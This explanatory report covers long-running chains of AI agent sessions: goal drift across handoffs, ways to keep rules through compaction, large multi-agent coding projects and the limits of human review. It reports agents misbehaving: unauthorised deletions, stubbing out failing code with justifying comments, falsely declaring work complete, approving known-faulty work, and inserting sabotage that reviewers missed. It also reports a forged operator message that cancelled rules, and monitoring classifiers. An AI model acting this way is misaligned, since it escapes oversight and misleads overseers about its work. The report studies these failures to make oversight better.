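Starting a fresh session would not remove all of the drift, because some of it is in the work already done. In a version where the agent had to switch from low emissions to profit, most successors put each new quarter's money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A session that had never seen the transcript would inherit the same portfolio. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes the general point that resetting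 an agent's memory does not undo what it has done, such as sending money or deleting messages. In the code rewrite, session 42 might translate its own module properly but leave a bad shortcut from session 30 in place, since its assignment does not cover session 30's work.

More explicit instructions may reduce this drift. When Menon and colleagues specified that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal, GPT-5-mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistent, but the effect on the other models was small. Inherited drift was also much weaker in a second test, where agents sorted emergency patients into a queue, and only Qwen3-235B still showed much of it. That task is simpler, and an agent that re-sorts a queue has little old work to undo.

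Leaving out the transcript has a drawback, because successors of similar ability repaired software better when they had all of it. The transcript can also help a session keep to its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcript than when it continued its own, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Storing the transcript in searchable form, as suggested earlier, would keep its facts available without putting hundreds of examples of earlier behaviour into the session's context.

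A transcript can also keep a model from following a deliberate change of goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. If a person uses a handoff to redirect a project, the next session may do better without the old transcript.

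Short assignments can cause their own kind of drift. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with one role in a larger project may put that role ahead of the project's goal. A common case is a checking agent that rejects work that already meets the requirements. These false rejections use up retries, as in the earlier ten-piece example.

Less drift also has a drawback for safety. Menon and colleagues observe that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents have trouble keeping to a goal over long contexts. As models get better at keeping the goals people give them, they may also get better at keeping goals that people did not intend.

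### Keeping rules in force

Researchers have measured several remedies, though with different models and tests, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Remedy | What the test measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule once after compaction | Sessions with unauthorised deletions (Wang and colleagues) | 30% | 13% |
| Keep a separate list of rules and add it to every summary | Choices that followed the rule (Wang and colleagues) | 54% | 93–96% |
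| Protect the rule's exact words from compaction | Forbidden actions (Chen) | 30% | 0% |
| Restore the full rule in a weakened note | Forbidden actions (Sun and colleagues) | 85% | 0% |
| Tell the next agent to check authorisation first | Forbidden actions (Sun and colleagues) | 85% | 2% |

The 54% in the second row is close to chance, because each question had two possible answers. The gap between 13% in the first row and 0% in the third may come from the length of the tests. Chen's episodes ended with a single decision, whereas the email agent kept working through the inbox and had many chances to go wrong.

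Storing rules outside the summary adds little overhead. Chen's protected rules took up about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed. A chain can do this more simply than a compacting agent, since the harness can open every session with the same file of original instructions. The instructions then don't depend on notes passed between sessions, so losses don't compound. In Chen's tests, compaction did not harm rules in the system prompt when the harness preserved that prompt.

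Rules that arise during the project are harder to protect. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user and add any lasting rule to the list. The model caught 90–95% of these rules, and they stay on the list because it is never summarised. But because the model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a condition that an agent discovers, such as the missing security approval.

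For those, the note needs a fixed place for the rule. Sun and colleagues used four fields, which recorded that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can allow it, and what to do meanwhile. The order to stop had the largest effect. In one comparison, adding only that order reduced forbidden actions from 81% to none, while adding only what had to happen first left them at 73%. With the order alone, though, a later session wouldn't know whom to ask for permission. Zerhoudi and colleagues add an automatic check that every rule has survived compaction, and mark the result unsafe if one is missing.

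Telling the next agent to check authorisation works almost as well for one action, but 95% of the notes in that test remained damaged. If a chain relied on this remedy alone, every later session would have to make the same check, because each would inherit the same misleading notes.

Permanent rules create the opposite problem, because some rules should end. For example, the block should be lifted once the security team approves the summary. Either a person must remove such rules, or any session can, in which case the chain again relies on each session's judgement of whether a rule still matters. In some of Chen's tests, a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled a protected rule. Agents then broke the rule 17% of the time, or 10% when the prompt warned that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen concludes that changes to the rules need a separate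 channel that text in the agent's context cannot imitate.

Agents may also read a rule and ignore it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instruction files in software projects with the code that agents submitted. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. The remaining option is to enforce the rule with software. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns instruction files into automatic checks on an agent's work. In the inbox test, a delete tool that required a click from the user would have prevented all 30 violations, whatever the summary left out.

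*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project at Salesforce in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The main agent's context was reset 47 times, and at every start it reread a file of the person's standing decisions. At one point a worker agent stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave expensive machines idle. The main agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness then blocked workers from stopping during a live job, and the failure did not recur. This was one project with no comparison, so it shows only that the method can work.

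Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. In the code rewrite, a program can easily reject any change to the test files. An instruction to ask the programmer whenever the old code's purpose is unclear would be much harder to enforce, because the program cannot detect whether session 41 understood the code or guessed.

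## How working chains are organised and what coordination costs

Developers run chains and teams of agents on large projects. Most keep the plan, the rules and a record of progress in files that each new session reads. Several have published accounts of their results, costs and failures.

### One feature per session

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when it was given only a short request for a large web application and run in a loop across many context windows. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. At other times, a session late in the project saw that some features worked and declared the job done.

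Anthropic's remedy begins with a first session, the initialiser, which writes a script that starts the application, a progress file, a first entry in the code history, and a list of everything the application must do. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat site, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and marked as not yet passing. A later session that might otherwise stop early can see from the list what is missing. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) adds that the list uses JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text.

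Every later session reads the progress file, starts the application and checks that it still works. It then chooses one feature that does not pass, builds it and tests it in a browser as a user would. If the feature works, the session saves the code, marks the feature as passing and updates the progress file. The next session starts with an empty context.

In Anthropic's design, the check at the start of each session lets the agent find and repair a damaged handoff before adding anything new. The chain can therefore survive many bad handoffs, provided the damage shows up when the application runs. The earlier ten-piece example treated a damaged handoff as fatal. If that were so, 200 handoffs that each keep the work intact 97% of the time would all succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

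The design has two weaknesses. First, the session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Second, the initialiser makes hundreds of decisions before any session has written code, and according to Prabaker and Wilson, later sessions had to carry out the mistaken ones.

A later design from Anthropic uses three agents, each with its own context. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product description. It leaves out technical details because an early technical mistake would spread to everything built on it. A generator then builds the product in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what to build and how to test it, and an evaluator raises objections until the two agree on a written contract. The evaluator later uses the running program and grades it against that contract. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails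 and the generator receives the evaluator's criticism.

Claude was a poor evaluator at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer who built the system had to read the evaluator's logs, look for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions. The grading was reasonable only after several rounds of this.

Anthropic tested the three-agent design by asking for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced an editor that looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The three agents produced a game that worked. Their run took about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent.

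The comparison favours the team. Its planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the team and the single agent were not building the same thing. The $200 would also have paid for more than twenty attempts by the single agent, and an evaluator could have picked the best. Anthropic ran the agents in this test as continuous sessions with compaction, so the result is evidence for a separate checker but provides little evidence about fresh starts.

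### A compiler and a rewrite

Three larger projects from 2026 went further. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a program that translates C code into machine code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser built by agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The third project is Sumner's rewrite of Bun. All three accounts come from employees of companies that sell the models or the tools.

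| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | Several hundred | Up to 64 |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | No figure | About $165,000 |
| People's part during the run | Improving the tests | None | One engineer monitoring and changing instructions |

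The compiler is the closest of the three to a plain chain. A script of about ten lines started a Claude session with a fixed prompt and started another whenever one ended. Sixteen copies of this loop ran in parallel, each running about 125 sessions in a row that averaged under three hours. Each new session read the project's notes and progress files, then claimed a task by creating a file named after it, which stopped other agents from taking the same one. It did the work, merged it with everyone else's changes, deleted the claim and ended. The agents had no orchestrator and did not message one another. No person intervened between sessions either, so this was a working example of the loop discussed earlier, in which a harness keeps launching sessions towards one objective.

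Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents used them to decide what to do next. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini's solution was to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. Checking single files could not catch these, so finding them took a further search through pairs of files.

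The finished compiler builds a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on standard PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. New features and repairs often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, which suggests that more sessions of the same model would not have helped much.

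Sumner did more preparation for the Bun rewrite. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express the old code's patterns in the new language, and had Claude write up the result as a guide for every later agent. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. In each loop, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections, so at the peak of 64 agents, about 16 were writing code and 48 were checking or correcting it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

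The first full run failed within about two minutes. The agents shared working copies of the code, and one of them ran a command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes. Another restored the changes, and a third discarded them. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases he changed the instructions and left the agents to fix the code.

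Sumner counts about 16,000 compiler errors, which agents fixed in 1,610 saved changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's figure of roughly 1,600 errors, quoted earlier, is probably the number of changes.

The new version passed Bun's whole test suite before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the fault appeared only in those versions. The rewrite is in everyday use, and Willison (2026) found it in his own copy of Claude Code.

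### From equal agents to planners

Cursor's browser project went through several designs. In the first, all agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three. Removing the locks reduced waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

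Carlini's sixteen agents also used locks, with better results. Each lock covered a single task, so an agent that held one for hours did not delay the others. His agents could also see from the tests which problems remained, whereas Lin's had to decide that for themselves.

Cursor next divided the roles. A planner set out the work, an executor handed it to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. Every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the round ended. The team then merged planning into the executor and removed the judge, which left the executor with about ten duties, including planning, reviewing, merging and deciding when to stop. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and announced that the project was complete when it wasn't.

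In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. It creates tasks and hands any large enough part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends a single handoff note to the planner that requested it. The note covers what the worker did, how it departed from the task, what it found and any concerns. Workers do not communicate with each other and have no information about the wider project.

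This system saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak, partly because Lin gave up strict checks. When every change had to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor also dropped an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Lin says the number of errors then stayed small and steady, and suggests a final repair pass before any release. A chain that runs one session at a time has less reason to give up strict checks, because stopping to fix a fault holds up only one agent.

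The browser was never meant for outside users, and Lin expected its code to have imperfections. An early version's design could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. Another Cursor project, which moved the company's own code from one web framework to another, took over three weeks and still needed careful human review at the end.

### Teams on a fixed budget

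None of these builders ran a careful comparison with one agent on the same job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did so on much smaller tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
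- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

All five arrangements used the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, which the agents in each team had to share. The changes in the table are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

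| Tasks | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained because it splits into separate enquiries, such as company filings, regulatory news and day-to-day operations, which agents can pursue at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team then used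 much of its budget on messages.

Coordinating several agents took more turns than using a single agent, which averaged 7.2 per task. Independent teams took 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues sometimes describe these percentages as extra tokens, but the percentages match the turn counts. The paper is also unclear about how equal the token budgets were. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Unless they counted different tokens, this contradicts their finding that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent, since both succeeded about 46% of the time.

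The paper's "error amplification" scores, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, estimate from records of the agents' work how much extra effort coordination failures caused. They don't measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and the single agent 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while centralised teams failed about as often as the single agent. The checking still reduced some kinds of error. For example, centralised teams overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents.

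Kim and colleagues drew on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to classify the errors. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, and it groups 14 kinds of failure under poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. The large projects had failures in all three groups. Cursor's early instructions led to an unusable design, Sumner's agents discarded one another's changes, and Anthropic's evaluator approved work that it had found to be faulty. A plain chain avoids some misalignment failures because only one session works at a time, but it is just as prone to the other two groups.

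### When a second agent stops helping

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while the team still has to pay for its messages. In their statistical model, leaving aside smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

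where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero when P is about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second number is no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that accounts for all the data coming from six sets of tasks. The table also includes an exception at 62.9%, where decentralised teams still helped with office tasks. But the rule held in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work.

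The full model accounts for about 37% of the variation in results, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. It picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but these came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it. It is much worse at predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

More important for chains, the study did not test successive sessions. Its teams divided one budget among agents that mostly worked at the same time, whereas each session in a chain has its own full budget and context window. The trials were also too short for a single agent to fill its context or lose track of the project. A session in the compiler project produced about 70,000 tokens on average, roughly fifteen times the reasoning in one of these trials. The −70% result therefore doesn't imply that a chain would do badly on work with dependent steps.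 The study is more useful as a guide to the work within each session. If one agent can already translate a module reliably, giving that module to a team will probably waste money.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. In Kim and colleagues' data, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents in a centralised team.

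Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, put the most efficient size at about eight. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications and measured the number of tokens per agent, which was lowest at six to eight agents. However, the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. If a project has a fixed cost F, each agent adds a cost a, and communication adds a cost b times the square of the number of agents n, the cost per agent is

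F/n + a + bn

Token use per agent is lowest when n is the square root of F/b, which gives a team of eight. Total token use rises with every extra agent, so a single agent uses the fewest tokens overall. The curve also leaves out the quality of the applications, so it can't show whether a team of eight is worth the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues then proposed a structured team with a coordinator and specialised roles, which matched other multi-agent systems on quality and token use but took longer.

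### Letting the division change

Cursor ran a team of several hundred agents, which looks impossible by these measures. Its workers never talked to each other, and planners created new branches only where the project seemed to divide, so a fixed team size means less in such a system. Later in 2026, Lin tested an improved version in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The old and new versions both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or knowing which tests would grade the result.

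With Grok 4.5, the old version saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. Most of this work was wasted. Agents made conflicting changes to the same files more than 70,000 times before Lin's team paused the run, and different planners built three separate packages for the same part of the database. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80% on the tests. Across all four combinations of models, the new version scored 73–85% after four hours and the old one 11–77%. Every run of the new version eventually passed all the tests.

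The new version changed many things at once, so it's impossible to tell from the results which change mattered most. Planners had to make design decisions themselves, make sure no two branches settled the same question, and record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolved conflicts between workers. Several reviewers checked the work, some seeing the worker's full record and others only its output. Lin suspects that using several reviewers did much to keep quality up, and says the reviews cost far less than the work they checked.

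The cost of a run depended mostly on which model did the routine work. With GPT-5.5 in every role, a run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Planner costs differed much less, at about $1,200 and $900. This fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that a weaker model does better when it can use a stronger model's thinking.

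Lin attributes the system's success to separating planning from coding, which resembles the case for short sessions. Planners write no code, so details don't crowd the plan out of their context, and each worker can use its whole context for one task because the planning is done elsewhere. But Lin reports no results for a single agent on this task, so we don't know whether one agent could have built the same database at a lower cost.

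The design also puts a long-running agent back at the top. Cursor's root planner is responsible for the whole project, and it receives reports and issues tasks until the end. Its workers have short, limited jobs, but the planner has the kind of long-term objective that the safety proposal tries to avoid giving any AI.

Anthropic's first chain and Carlini's compiler had no such agent. Their plans were in a feature list or a set of tests, which a person can read and change before any session starts work. This was possible because the chat site, the C language and Linux already existed, so someone could specify in advance what the finished product had to do. Cursor's team revised the browser's instructions during the project because they were still learning what to ask for.

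## Human review at handoffs and the limits of reviewers' time

A chain can give people regular chances to correct a project, as Cursor's team did with its browser, if a human reviews the work at handoffs. The reviewer's job is to catch errors, bring the work back to its goal if it has drifted, and decide whether to continue.

To find errors, a reviewer needs the changes and the test results. To notice drift, she needs the original instructions from a source other than the handoff note, since notes can omit or weaken rules. To decide whether the project should continue, she needs to know what is left to do, what has failed and which assumptions nobody has tested.

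*Agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (slhck.info, 2026), a developer's account, describes a note that the agent writes at a handoff. In it, the agent restates the original goal, summarises the work so far, points to the important files and sets out the next steps. It also lists "undocumented gotchas", such as dead ends and doubtful assumptions that never reached the code. The developer prefers these notes to compaction, which gave no clear view of what the summary had kept. Such written records also help a person who returns to a project after two or three days and has forgotten why it took one direction over another.

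Reviewers often have questions that a handoff note doesn't cover. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI coding, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. In a chain, the author is a session that has already ended. The harness can reload that session's record and put the reviewer's question to the same model, but only if it kept the record.

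### How many agents one person can review

If reviewing a handoff takes 20 minutes on average, a chain of a hundred sessions needs about 33 hours of reviewing, which one person can easily fit into three weeks. This becomes difficult when the same person reviews many chains at once, because handoffs arrive at irregular times and have to queue.

In the standard model of such a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average time from a handoff's arrival to the end of its review is

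S/(1 − ρ)

where S is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. At 80% of capacity, this is 20/0.2 = 100 minutes, or 1 hour 40 minutes. At 95%, it is 20/0.05 = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the figures would be 1 hour and 3 hours 30 minutes.

The hundred five-hour sessions of the code rewrite already fill the three weeks. Even with a reviewer always on duty, waiting for review would add about a week if reviewers are at 80% of capacity and about four weeks at 95%. If the reviewer works eight hours a day, a handoff that arrives at a random hour waits on average 5 hours 20 minutes longer for her to come back to work.

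A reviewer also gains very little by working close to capacity. At 80% of capacity, she can keep 12 agents at work on five-hour sessions, with an average of four more handoffs waiting or under review. At 95%, she can keep about 14 agents at work, but an average of 19 handoffs are waiting or under review.

Shorter sessions reduce the number of agents a reviewer can serve. If each session lasts L, each review takes S, and the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of her time, the number of agents at work is ρL/S. The table sets ρ at 80% throughout. The third column assumes that 10 of the 20 minutes of review are spent recalling the project, whatever the length of the session, and that the other 10 shrink in proportion to the work.

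| Session length | Agents at work if every review takes 20 minutes | Agents at work if shorter sessions take less time to review | Time per review if 12 agents must stay at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12 | 12 | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.8 | 1.5 | 80 seconds |

If sessions last 20 minutes and each gets a full review, one person can't keep even one agent busy. A developer who wants both short sessions and many agents must hire more reviewers or accept reviews that last a minute or two. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of the nearly 2,000 sessions in Carlini's compiler project would have taken about 670 hours, or 17 forty-hour weeks.

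In practice, people manage only a few agents at a time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who had plenty of experience running several coding agents at once, and most ran two to four. The researchers then built a tool that plans tasks, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed 63% more work with the tool and supervised about one more agent at their busiest, but they reported no significant gain in their sense of control or in how well they could redirect the agents.

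### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading them.

In a controlled experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers protecting their own systems may well do better, since the testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. If reviewers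 caught 13.6% of bad pieces of work, the earlier ten-piece project would succeed only about 9% of the time with lossless handoffs, compared with 6% without any check.

People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it was bad, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But if handoffs are few, reviewing one is more like judging a plan than approving one command among dozens.

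Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may simply have changed it to suit their preferences. Neither figure measures whether people intervene at the right moments.

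### Code review under load

Programmers had a checkpoint of this kind before AI agents. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. AI has greatly increased the number of changes waiting for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached its goal. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

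The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did fixes soon after a merge. Much of the lost human review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same problems. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues say their measures would miss many defects and maintenance problems, so the results rule out only a sudden fall in quality.

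The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey described similar pressure. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, but these self-reports fit the company's records.

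Public projects get even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in only 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes that get no review has been falling steadily but is still higher than the share for changes written by people.

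### What careful reviewers find

Careful human review finds faults that tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software faults used in the handoff experiments. They didn't know which fixes came from AI. After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were poorly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

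The models were older and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. A chain could allow revision by giving a new session the work and the reviewer's comments.

The adjustment for inconsistency matters for chains too. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. If a reviewer caught every bad piece in the ten-piece project but also rejected 32% of the good ones, the chance of completing the project within three tries per piece would fall from 87% to 30%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because real reviewers can ask for a small correction instead of using up a whole try.

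METR's results partly support Carlsmith's premise that a person can recognise a good step that she could not have produced, because the maintainers found real faults in work that had passed its tests. But the fixes were small, usually about 17 lines in the human versions, and the maintainers could have written them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether reviewers can judge work beyond their own ability. If experts disagree this often over small fixes, they will probably disagree more over the next step in a year-long business plan.

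In another, less encouraging experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers working with coding agents failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The researchers attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review, 22% to plausible cover stories and 11% to trust built up through routine use. More time might fix minimal review. The cover stories count more directly against Carlsmith's premise, because a plausible explanation was enough to make a harmful step look good.

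Most of the evidence in this section is about reviewers' attention rather than their ability. The person in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example considers one step at a time and has a great deal at stake. A reviewer with 80 seconds per handoff may miss bad steps that she would catch if she had an hour. In Carlsmith's example, the person's approval is also the AI's reward, so carelessly approving a bad step both lets it through and teaches the AI that such steps are rewarded.

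### Reviewing only risky handoffs

A reviewer with limited time could check only the handoffs where mistakes would do the most damage. Reviewing one handoff in five would cut her load from 80% of her capacity to 16%, and each selected handoff would finish review in about 24 minutes instead of 100. Or she could spend a full hour on each selected handoff and still use less than half her capacity.

Selecting the right fifth is difficult. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does this for single actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. A second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions such as running commands or contacting outside services. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts a person for input.

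In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

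A filter like this flags dangerous actions, so it can miss faulty work, which is often harmless to carry out. It would have missed the choice of data format in the earlier example because that was an ordinary edit inside the project, and the format proved unworkable only in session 60. slhck.info suggests choosing what to review by stage instead, with reviews after the initial investigation, before major design decisions, at handoffs and before releases. That could catch the bad format, but only if somebody recognised at the time that the choice was a major one. The account gives no measurements of how well this works.

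### Random samples

Reviewing a random tenth of handoffs saves 90% of the reviewer's time but catches few individual errors. Even if she recognises 90% of the bad pieces she sees, she catches only 9% of all bad pieces. The ten-piece project would then succeed about 8% of the time, compared with 6% without review.

Sampling is better at finding recurring behaviour than one-off behaviour. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of checking each session and never misses a violation in those she checks, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one violation when 20 of a hundred sessions break a rule. When only one session does, her chance is 10%. Sampling also shows how much a risk filter misses, since the sample will include some handoffs that the filter passed as safe. But small samples give weak assurance, as finding no faults in 30 handoffs is still compatible with a true fault rate of nearly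 10%.

None of the studies described here measured random sampling in a chain. Developers could test it by planting known faults in some handoffs, much as the vendor planted dangerous commands, and counting how many reviewers find. That would also show whether the reviewers' attention fades over a day.

### Letting other models review first

Models don't tire as people do, and in the experiment with 1,053 testers, the performance of Anthropic's classifier did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with deliberately malicious actions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

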